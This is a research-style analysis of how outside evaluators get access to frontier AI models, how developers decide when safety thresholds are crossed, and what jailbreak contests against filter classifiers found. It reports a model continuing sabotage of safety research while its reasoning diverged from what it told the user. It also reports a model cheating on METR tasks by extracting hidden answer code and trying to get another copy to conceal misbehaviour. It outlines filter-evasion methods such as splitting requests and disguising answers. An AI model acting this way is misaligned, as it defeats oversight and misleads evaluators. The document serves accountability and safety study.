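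METR and Epoch AI tested the model before the announcement. Government organisations and other groups examined its risks in cybersecurity, loss of control, CBRN weapons and harmful manipulation. Eleos AI Research and a clinical psychiatrist assessed its welfare.

Many testers had early versions. Andon Labs, which has AI models run simulated businesses, found that one version turned a competitor into a dependent customer and then threatened to cut off its supplies. Anthropic valued this finding because it had done little testing of that kind itself. It regretted being unable to give Andon the final model.

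Other testers had access to two unreleased checkpoints of Mythos Preview and the model's full written reasoning. They showed each checkpoint transcripts in which an AI agent had already begun to sabotage safety research. The earlier checkpoint continued the sabotage in 12 percent of cases and the later one in 7 percent, compared with 3 percent for the older Claude Opus 4.6. Results from an early version can thus be well out of date by the time of release. In 65 percent of the cases where Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning didn't match what it wrote for the user, which testers could not have discovered from the final output alone.

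Anthropic describes the tests of automated AI research as "severely time constrained". The model rediscovered four of the five main insights behind an unpublished machine-learning task and missed the fifth, partly because it ran out of time. In cybersecurity tests, it completed a simulated attack that would take an expert more than ten hours, and its performance was still improving as testers let it generate more text. Both sets of results are therefore lower bounds on what the model can do. Outside testers presumably had the model for six weeks at most, but Anthropic's account doesn't include the dates of their work.

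An evaluator can have access to a dangerous model without the public learning much as a result. Anthropic itself summarised most of the findings above, often without naming the tester, so readers can't easily ask the tester whether the summary is fair. METR tested Mythos Preview, but its list of evaluation reports has no entry for that model.

### Who qualified for Project Glasswing?

Anthropic shared Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing with organisations that could use it to find and fix flaws in important software. It named 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. This is why some accounts say about 40 organisations and others say about 50.

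On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations to the project, each of which had to meet its security requirements before getting access. By then, the original partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws.

Partners had fewer restrictions than ordinary customers would have had, though the terms limited them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic monitored them for cyber misuse but didn't block requests that its classifiers flagged, because a defender may need to write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real.

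Being a safety researcher therefore didn't qualify anyone for access. A safety researcher who worked for a partner could have used the model to look for bugs, but the terms wouldn't have allowed them to test Anthropic's judgement about biological weapons. None of the named launch partners is an independent AI safety organisation. Google was a named partner even though it develops competing models, so fear of showing the model to a competitor can't fully explain who was left out.

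Anthropic's official testers got access separately, which shows that the company did not see Glasswing as its main source of outside scrutiny. Counting the 200 partner organisations as 200 checks on its safety claims would be misleading. Their bug reports are still good evidence about one ability, and so many partners probably found more bugs than a handful of evaluators would have.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

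OpenAI offered more people access to a model with similar hacking abilities. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* describes the three tiers of OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme and how each responds to a request for an exploit of a known software flaw.

| Tier | Who it is for | Response to the request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards | The public | Refuses |
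| GPT-5.5 with relaxed filters | Vetted users doing defensive work | Writes the exploit and documents it |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure | Runs the attack on a test server and takes control of it |

OpenAI says GPT-5.5-Cyber is less restricted than the ordinary model but no more capable, and that it still blocks password theft and attacks on other people's systems. From 1 June 2026, individual users of the top tier also needed a phishing-resistant login method. Launch partners included Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which were also launch partners in Glasswing.

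A researcher who studies software flaws has a better chance of qualifying here than under Glasswing, because the middle tier is open to a wider range of defensive work. A vetted user could also learn how much the filters hide by giving the public model and the relaxed one the same task. But the tiers are for defenders, and The Decoder describes none for people checking OpenAI's safety claims. Even the top tier doesn't include access to the model's internals.

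A source told Axios that GPT-5.5-Cyber was roughly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws. If that is right, two developers facing about the same danger chose to admit different numbers of outsiders, so danger alone doesn't determine access. The developer's policy probably matters a great deal too.

### What AISI could do that the public could not

AISI tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be chance.

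AISI also had access to GPT-6 Astra before its release and could test it with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The simulated supply-chain attacks that AISI reported in September took place under these conditions. A member of the public who tried to repeat the test on the released product would have to do so with the classifiers on.

AISI had similar freedom with Claude Mythos 5 in the July tests that led to its security incident. At the time, most people could use only Fable 5, the filtered counterpart. With these two models, a government institute could therefore do far more than an ordinary researcher.

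None of these tests went beyond black-box access, so they were better suited to showing what the models could do than what they couldn't.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

The fullest public description of an evaluator's access to a recent OpenAI model covers GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June 2026. METR (2026) had access to both the final version and a "railfree" version, which presumably lacked the usual guardrails, as well as the model's raw written reasoning. OpenAI also gave METR a guide to setting up its coding tool, answers to a questionnaire about risks, and details of incidents inside the company.

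METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes in half its attempts. The model cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours (with an enormous margin of error) if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

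METR considered none of these figures reliable. It still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based partly on the long-term trend in AI progress and on test scores that OpenAI had supplied. So although METR had much more access than the public, it still relied on the developer's evidence for an important judgement.

OpenAI also told METR that Sol had tried to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported this. But it warned that a future model might show fewer problems only because it had become better at avoiding detection. Finding out whether this had happened would require deeper access to the company's internal systems than an ordinary pre-release test provides.

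### What METR saw behind Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also examined the arguments Anthropic makes for the safety of its models. It published three reviews between October 2025 and May 2026.

| Review | Models and risk | What METR saw besides the public report | From start to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 and 4.1, sabotage | Unredacted report, internal review, sample test data, evidence on an autonomy threshold, written answers and one staff interview | About 10 weeks |
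| March 2026 | Opus 4.6, sabotage | Five redacted passages, draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions | About 4 weeks |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.6, automated research | Survey questions, results of internal monitoring, internal review and material from the March review | About 9 weeks |

In the first review, METR asked how much pressure training had put on Opus 4's written reasoning. This mattered because a model that is penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to hide them. Anthropic first replied that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR found this weakness in the safety argument by asking questions, without needing to run the model.

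METR had less success checking other answers. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's replies, but had spoken to only one by the time it published. It also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models.

In its March review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 acting against its developers' wishes was very low. But METR was unsure about one of the main supporting claims, that the model could hardly have hidden misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. Anthropic had told METR privately that one of its sabotage tests had methodological problems. These probably made the model look more capable than it was, but they made METR slightly more suspicious of the other experiments.

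The third review was the most critical. Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research was a survey of 16 employees. Five of them initially gave answers suggesting that the model might soon replace an entry-level researcher. After following up, Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR pointed out that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". In addition, the lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", which could mean anything from almost impossible to nearly even odds (METR, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

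METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. Some of the confidence in the March review had also come from several weeks of public use without a major incident.

When only vetted organisations can use a model, evaluators lose evidence from public use, one of the kinds of evidence METR relied on in both 2026 reviews. To reach the same confidence, they would need better access to the model or to the developer's records of how people use it. Evidence from public use also has limits, since some dangerous abilities might not show up in a few months.

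METR stated that its May review also did not apply to Anthropic's most capable model, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced a month earlier. Anthropic planned to show some outside reviewers the redacted parts of its separate report on that model's alignment risks. According to METR's *Updates*, METR's next published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in October and November 2026, covered the August report. Mowshowitz observed in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's oversight trust had not itself requested a review of the August report.

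METR had a different kind of access in March, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Between February and March, METR also ran a pilot assessment of internal AI agents with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (*Frontier Risk Report*, 2026). METR published no evaluation reports on individual models between November 2025 and June 2026, so counting those reports alone would understate how closely it was examining developers.

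### Did more dangerous models get less scrutiny?

The next table brings the main models together. A dash marks a missing entry and doesn't imply that the developer kept the information secret.

| Model | Threshold status | Who could use it | Known outside testers | Access | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Before thresholds | Public | METR | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | ASL-3 as a precaution | Public, with filters | Apollo; METR reviewed the risk report later | Early checkpoint for Apollo; internal evidence for METR | About 10 weeks for METR's review; – for Apollo |
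| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | High in biology | Public | – | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | ASL-3 | Public, with filters | Apollo, AISI | – | Under a week |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Restricted for hacking ability, but not because of a threshold | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | METR, Epoch AI, Andon Labs, AISI and others | Early versions; full written reasoning for some | –, but too short for some tests |
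| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber (spring 2026) | – | Public with filters; vetted defenders with fewer | AISI | – | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Below CB-2 | Vetted users; public had filtered Fable 5 | AISI | Cyber filters off | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Critical in cybersecurity | Public, with cyber filters | AISI | Version from before release, cyber classifiers off | – |

As models have become more dangerous, the number of people with access has fallen most clearly among unaffiliated researchers. They could study Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 through the public products, but they couldn't study Mythos Preview that way, and for Mythos 5 they had only a filtered counterpart. There is no similar decline among contracted evaluators and government institutes. Anthropic used more named testers for Mythos Preview than the two known for Sonnet 4.5, although some of that difference may come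 from fuller disclosure.

Astra also doesn't fit a simple rule that more dangerous models go to fewer people. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the highest cybersecurity level in its framework and still released a filtered version to the public. Mythos Preview had far fewer users, even though no threshold required Anthropic to restrict it.

There is no sign that official testers got shallower access as models became more dangerous. By 2026 some testers had models with the filters off, the models' full written reasoning, or internal company documents. But the table includes no confirmed case of an outside evaluator fine-tuning one of these models or reading its activations, which are the deeper kinds of access that could best support a claim of safety.

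Access to documents followed a less reassuring pattern. METR's detailed reviews before October 2026 covered Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.6, but the more capable Mythos Preview had no comparable published review. This is weak evidence that more capable models get less scrutiny, because detailed reviews take weeks and will often lag behind the newest model.

The figures can't show a trend in how much time outsiders get. The only firm figure for testing a model before release is for Sonnet 4.5, where testing was limited to less than a week. METR's reviews took between four and ten weeks, but that isn't directly comparable with time spent testing a model, because the reviews mostly involved reading evidence and asking questions, and part of the time went on revisions and approval.

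A restricted release could give evaluators more time, since they could keep testing after the announcement without delaying a public launch. If Anthropic used Mythos Preview's restricted release this way, the table doesn't show it. The pause in outside cyber tests during the summer of 2026 left evaluators less time to test some of Anthropic's later models.

The models also differ in ways unrelated to danger. They span more than three years, during which evaluators became better funded. METR was in its first full year in 2023, and by August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. OpenAI and Anthropic have different rules, and a company has more to lose from delaying a model it expects to sell widely.

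Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview make a better comparison, because Anthropic released them only a few months apart. Both had outside testing, but only Opus 4.6 had general public use and published METR reviews based on non-public evidence. Mythos Preview, the more capable model, therefore had less publicly visible scrutiny. Whether it had less scrutiny in total depends on what its private testers found and how long they had. Anthropic could answer much of that by publishing the dates and terms of each tester's access.

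## Who decides that a threshold is crossed, and what power does that give?

In every case in that history, the company that built the model decided whether it had crossed a threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI write their own thresholds, run most of the tests, interpret the results and can rewrite the rules. Outsiders can supply evidence, but OpenAI describes their evaluations as a supplement to those it runs under its own framework.

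Anthropic updated two of its thresholds, for automated AI research and for novel weapons, between its previous Risk Report and the August 2026 one. Some updating is sensible, because the first thresholds were set before anyone knew what later models would be good at. But "below the threshold" may mean different things in successive reports, so a reader who wants to know whether the models have become more dangerous has to compare the thresholds as well as the conclusions.

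### What a company gains from each verdict

When a company declares that a threshold has been crossed, it has to pay for extra safeguards, which at OpenAI's Critical level can also delay development. But the company also gains a security reason for turning away outsiders, who can rarely test that reason, and it signals to customers and investors that its model is powerful.

A company that places a model below the threshold avoids the extra safeguards. Anthropic can also avoid an outside review this way, because its policy requires one only for models past the AI research threshold. But outside review is needed more when a company places a model below the threshold, because that conclusion is harder to support.

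Companies have incentives to give either answer, so the incentives don't show that they lean towards one. They do give companies a reason to add safeguards without deciding whether the model has the ability. Anthropic took this position on Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI held it on Astra for 25 days.

### Claude Opus 4 and the missing tests

Anthropic called its decision to put Opus 4 under ASL-3 a "precautionary and provisional action" and planned further tests that could have allowed a return to the weaker ASL-2 protections. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the model had done better than earlier ones in internal tests of advising novices on biological weapons. Anthropic also announced that it had ruled out the need for ASL-4, according to Obsolete.

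The dispute was about ASL-4. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define each level in advance, including "warning sign evaluations", which are tests meant to show that a model is getting close to that level. By May 2025, its policy described the ASL-4 abilities in general terms but didn't include those tests. Obsolete accused the company of quietly dropping the promise, since the main version history on its website didn't flag the change.

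Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and pointed to the past versions on its website. A marked-up document linked from the same page does discuss the change. The company also denied that it could alter its commitments whenever it liked. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

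This answers the charge of secrecy fairly well, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint that Anthropic was judging itself, because everyone in that process is part of the company's own governance. The trust was supposed to be the independent part, but it may have been behind schedule in appointing directors. It was due to appoint three of five by November 2024, and six months later Obsolete found only four directors in total on Anthropic's website.

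Outsiders had little need to check the decision to apply ASL-3, because it erred on the side of caution. The claim that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 needed checking more, but without published tests for warning signs, outsiders could not say what result would have proved it wrong. Researchers could use Opus 4 themselves, but its filters covered the subject they would have needed to test.

They also couldn't check whether the safeguards were running everywhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in the safeguards on contractors' sessions that lasted from May 2025 until April 2026, which Anthropic disclosed in the August 2026 Risk Report. Prompting the public product would not have revealed this gap, but an auditor with access to the company's logs might have found it months earlier.

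### Astra's 25 days

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it "cannot rule out" that Astra has Critical cyber capability, but stressed that it had not yet classified the model as Critical. It based the announcement on internal tests from the previous few days and on expert assessments, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI's Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI also promised to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model's hacking ability before deployment. OpenAI designated the model Critical on 1 September.

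An outsider with an unfiltered version could check this verdict more easily than Anthropic's claim about ASL-4. If Astra produced the attacks that the threshold describes, the makers of the targeted systems could confirm the flaws. A few successes would be enough to show that the model had crossed the threshold, though people could still argue over which systems count as well protected. AISI had such a version before the release but published its results after OpenAI made the designation, so the public couldn't use them to judge the decision at the time.

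The date Astra crossed the threshold is harder to check, and it matters because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development. In August the company paused Astra work that didn't meet its stricter security requirements, so some such work must have been under way until then. If the model was already Critical in July, OpenAI had been running it with weaker protection than the framework requires. To find out, an evaluator would need earlier checkpoints and the dates of the internal tests, because neither the designation nor any test of the finished model would show when Astra became Critical.

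### When an outsider reaches a different verdict

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic invited METR to examine a verdict in much more detail and gave it 11 weeks with internal data and staff. Anthropic had judged in August that it hadn't reached the threshold for automated AI research, which a model can cross by doubling the speed of progress. Before reaching that threshold, Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor what happens inside its own AI development, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems).

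METR partly disagreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026). It accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models covered by Anthropic's report, those up to 15 July, was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time."

METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A doubling falls well inside that interval, so two honest judges could disagree about whether the rate had doubled. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI and saw no clear bottleneck ahead, though it was unsure about both. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from her colleagues' report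 that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the line already.

When the evidence is this close to the threshold, the decision depends on where the burden of proof lies. The companies added safeguards for Opus 4 and Astra because they couldn't rule out the dangerous ability. By that standard, METR's finding would have been enough to treat Anthropic's July models as past the research threshold. A developer that can choose whether to act when it can't rule out a crossing, or only when it believes one has happened, therefore keeps much of its power over the outcome even if all its measurements are accurate.

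METR's disagreement had no automatic effect, and Anthropic would still make the determination. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report on where the company stood under its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The public also had to take much of METR's reasoning on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

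Criticism can still change what a company publishes. In May, METR objected to Anthropic's evidence on automated research. It then expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its report, and prepared an updated review to match.

### Choosing evaluators and inviting them back

A developer that controls access also chooses who gets it and what they examine. The terms can vary greatly even when the same evaluator reviews the same document. While one METR team had its 11 weeks at Anthropic, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the same August report from its text alone.

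OpenAI has used this power to limit the scope of outside assessment. On 16 November 2026, it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, but the first phase covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of these four assessors but points out that nobody will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The assessors may therefore have nothing to report about how OpenAI decides that a model has crossed a threshold, even if their work is excellent.

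Payment is the more familiar worry, but an evaluator that refuses it, as METR does, still depends on developers for access. METR's published list of evaluations includes three with no company involvement, all of models from DeepSeek or Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. To test a closed model properly, METR needs the developer's invitation. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

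There is some direct evidence that this affects what evaluators write. METR and Redwood Research, the nonprofits that investigated the Hugging Face breach, stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, an effect that didn't require a threat from OpenAI.

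Reuters does not report any case of a developer dropping an evaluator in retaliation for a critical finding. Anthropic instead gave METR far more access after METR's harsh review in May, and OpenAI chose METR as an assessor after the Hugging Face report. But METR is unusually well known, and a company might find it easier to drop a smaller evaluator without anyone noticing.

Assessors can also be tied to developers through staff and investors. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations, because its checklist has assessors state only whether their staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor. METR could correctly answer "No" even though one member of its team at Anthropic was discussing a job there during the assessment. By comparison, the journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests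 from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman also notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, before its rival OpenAI picked Goodfire as an assessor. These are documented conflicts of interest, but he doesn't show that any of them changed a result.

Governments can also block outside access to a model, even when its developer wants to grant it. In October 2026 the Trump administration lifted a block on American developers giving AISI early access to their models, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

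### What evaluators have asked for

Evaluators set out their own terms in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated 18 September. It began with just over 100 signatories and had more than 200 by the time Reuters reported on it in October, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The letter has five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent and control what they write. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or pay them according to their findings.
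2. Companies should bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms of access, and should be able to speak directly to the company's board. Redactions should be narrow and limited in time.
4. Evaluators need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report.
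5. Evaluators should have the access of highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The signatories have an interest in this, since several run or work for organisations that evaluate models. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) questions whether the forum's twelve members meet the forum's own first condition. He links many of them to donors in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with close ties to the AI industry, and to former employees of the developers.

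That is a reason to write stricter rules on conflicts of interest, but not to reject the conditions, which would be just as useful to evaluators with no such ties. A more serious gap is that none of the five conditions gives evaluators any say in whether a model has crossed a threshold. An evaluator could have all five and still be in the position METR was in in November, with a published disagreement that the company is free to ignore.

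### Suspended accounts and the safe-harbour proposal

Unaffiliated researchers have no contract to negotiate. Developers can restrict their work through the terms of service, which may forbid the prompts a safety test requires, or by closing their accounts.

In *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, published in March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked developers for legal and technical protection for good-faith research. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules, and a technical one is a promise not to suspend their accounts for doing the research. The accompanying open letter warned AI companies not to repeat the mistakes of social media platforms, many of which had in effect banned research meant to hold them accountable. According to ReadWrite, the campaigners also wanted direct channels for reporting problems, so that researchers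 didn't have to embarrass a company in public to get its attention.

The letter is evidence that researchers feared bans and lawsuits, but it doesn't show how often companies used them. Fear alone can stop a project, especially when a researcher would lose an account they need for other work.

Developers' bug bounties and programmes for vetted users now offer some of the protection that a safe harbour would. The programmes for vetted users can also give researchers a less restricted model, which a promise not to suspend accounts would not. But the company first chooses the target or approves the person. A safe harbour would protect someone the company had never heard of, who was testing something it would rather not have tested.

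That protection is harder to offer for dangerous subjects. If a developer promised never to suspend researchers for asking about pathogens, anyone who wanted a pathogen could claim to be a researcher. A workable version might let the developer suspend accounts immediately in a few high-risk areas, as long as a person reviewed each case within days and restored access for legitimate users. The promise not to sue is easier to keep, because the developer has time to find out who someone is first.

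### Who else could decide?

The most far-reaching remedy is to have someone other than the developer decide whether a threshold has been crossed. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill under which outside experts would evaluate whether companies' frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. Judging whether a particular model has crossed a threshold takes more work. METR needed 11 weeks and extensive help from Anthropic's staff to judge one threshold, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received better information. Few companies would hold back a model that long for every threshold.

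A more practical rule would leave the decision with the developer but require it to treat a threshold as crossed unless an outside evaluator with adequate access agreed that it wasn't. Opus 4 and Astra show that companies can choose to work this way. The rule would have applied Anthropic's planned protections to its July models until METR was satisfied. It would give developers a reason to provide good access quickly, but also a strong reason to look for an evaluator who will agree with them, so it would be dangerous to adopt while developers still choose their own.

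Requiring developers to give reasons for refusing access would take very little work. For each refusal, a developer could record who had asked, what access they wanted, and whether the obstacle was security, commercial secrecy or a lack of staff. After a few models, these records would show whether refusals on security grounds really increase as models become more dangerous, which nobody can see now. Companies could write "security" every time, so somebody with clearance would have to check a sample against the details of the requests.

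An appeal is only useful if someone can overrule the refusal in time. Anthropic's trust could hear appeals, since it can already ask for an outside review, and so could the OpenAI board committee that oversees safety decisions. Each body is part of the company it would be checking, but has less at stake in a release date than the staff who manage the launch. An evaluator with less than a week to test a model can't wait a month for an answer, so appeals would suit suspended accounts and longer assessments better than tests just before a release.

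Having a third party choose evaluators would achieve more than having one pay them. METR already works without developers' money but still depends on their invitations, and Bak-Coleman objects that donors who pay instead may also have stakes in AI companies. A fund that all developers had to pay into would avoid both problems, as long as an independent body assigned the evaluators. Those evaluators would need a right of access, or the developer could decline to work with them.

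The body would also need enough qualified teams to choose from. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion to protect trade secrets would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would leave fewer teams available and make each more dependent on a single company's goodwill.

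## What is lost when unaffiliated researchers are shut out?

If only a few teams are qualified to examine models under agreement, a developer that shuts out everyone else loses the help of a much larger group. Unaffiliated researchers choose their own questions, so they may look where neither the developer nor its evaluators thought to. They also send in many reports that are wrong, trivial or already known.

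A year after proposing their safe harbour, Longpre and colleagues called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of flaw, and a way to pass each report to every company it affects, in their 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. These measures take staff and money, so they are worth adopting only if outsiders find flaws that chosen evaluators miss.

### Flaws that chosen testers did not report

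The US government, AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5, the filtered public counterpart of Mythos 5, before its launch in June 2026. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Within days of the launch, researchers at Amazon had found a narrower way past the filters. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*).

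The US government responded on 12 June with export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back* reports that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it couldn't check nationality in real time, and that the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic added a filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also opened a programme on the bug-bounty platform HackerOne for reporting cyber jailbreaks.

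This case only partly supports giving access to a wide pool of testers. Amazon was a Glasswing partner, so its researchers weren't unaffiliated. Anthropic says that weaker models could find the same software flaws, and its statement leaves open whether official testers had found narrow bypasses of their own. The case also shows a drawback of outside testing, because every user of Fable 5, including safety researchers, lost access for more than two weeks over a flaw that Anthropic considered minor.

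A clearer example involves a company's systems rather than its model. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported in September 2026 that three people from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI. They were taking part in OpenAI's bug bounty and reached an employee's ChatGPT account and the company's private code. According to Rai's *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems*, they reported the flaws without exploring sensitive information, and OpenAI fixed them. Developers restrict access partly because an outsider's systems may be easier to break into than their own, but in this case outsiders found flaws in the developer's systems.

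### Anthropic's contests

The best numbers come from contests in which Anthropic invited people to attack its constitutional classifiers, filters that read users' requests and the model's answers and block the dangerous ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first contest, for which the company picked 405 of 800 applicants. Those picked included professors, experienced red-teamers and newcomers, and about 183 of them took an active part.

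Contestants could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that got answers to all ten of the contest's questions about CBRN weapons. Each answer needed at least half the detail an unfiltered model would give. Contestants spent about 4,720 hours trying (90 percent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), and nobody succeeded. One report looked like a success but exposed a different problem, which was that Anthropic had set up the filter so that users could receive up to 128 more tokens after it flagged an answer.

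In February 2025 Anthropic opened a similar test to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants then did. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be universal and another borderline.

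The two tests weren't equally hard, so the results don't show that the public outperformed the invited experts. The public got instant grading, while most invited contestants got feedback once and could then try again. The invited group also faced a prototype so strict that it would have refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic. Luck could also explain the difference. If people found a universal jailbreak once every 3,700 hours on average, there would still be a 28 percent chance of finding none in 4,720 hours.

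Later rounds were more productive. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in the older filters. Some attackers split a request into harmless-looking pieces. Others had the model disguise its answer so that a filter reading only the answer couldn't recognise it. Several of the best methods in the public demo had worked in a similar way to this second attack. Anthropic replaced the old design with a filter that reads each answer together with the request, which roughly halved the rate of serious flaws. It then made the filter run on much less compute, partly by adding a probe that reads the protected model's activations. The final version refused 0.05 percent of real traffic.

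In the last four rows of the table, a serious flaw is a method that answered more than five of the eight questions.

| What people attacked | Effort | Serious flaws | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, invited contest | About 4,720 hours | 9 reports answered more than 6 of 10 questions | None |
| Public demo | About 3,700 hours | 4 participants answered all 8 questions | 1 |
| Older filters, later bounty | 695,000 queries | 13 | 4 |
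| Filter that reads request and answer together | 226,000 queries | 2 | 1 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 queries | 5 | None in the bounty, but other experts found some |
| Final version | 198,000 queries, about 1,736 hours | 1 | None |

The final version may be less of an improvement than it looks in the table. At the older filters' rate, 198,000 queries would have revealed three or four serious flaws on average, with about a 12 percent chance of one or none. That percentage is rough because it treats the queries as independent, although people learn from their failed attempts.

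Of these results, the one for the two-stage version is the strongest evidence against relying on a crowd alone. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak, but experts working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues don't identify these experts, but they thank AISI, CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the system, so the experts who succeeded may well have been a few chosen specialists.

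### What contests leave untested

These contests measure how much work it takes to get past a filter, using questions and a marking scheme the developer chose. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful invited contestants mostly scored well by asking a milder version of the question or getting very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected phrases. They think many of these answers would have helped an attacker much less than the scores implied.

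Bypassing a model's filters can also make the model worse at the task. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4, both of the kind that had beaten the older filters. The model's score on difficult science questions fell from 74 percent to 32 percent with one attack and 49 percent with the other. The gap worried them because it suggested that attackers could find methods that reduce performance less.

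Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, objected to the focus on universal jailbreaks because a method that works on only some questions also reveals a gap. Anthropic reasons that making a weapon takes many steps and that a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. If an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent.

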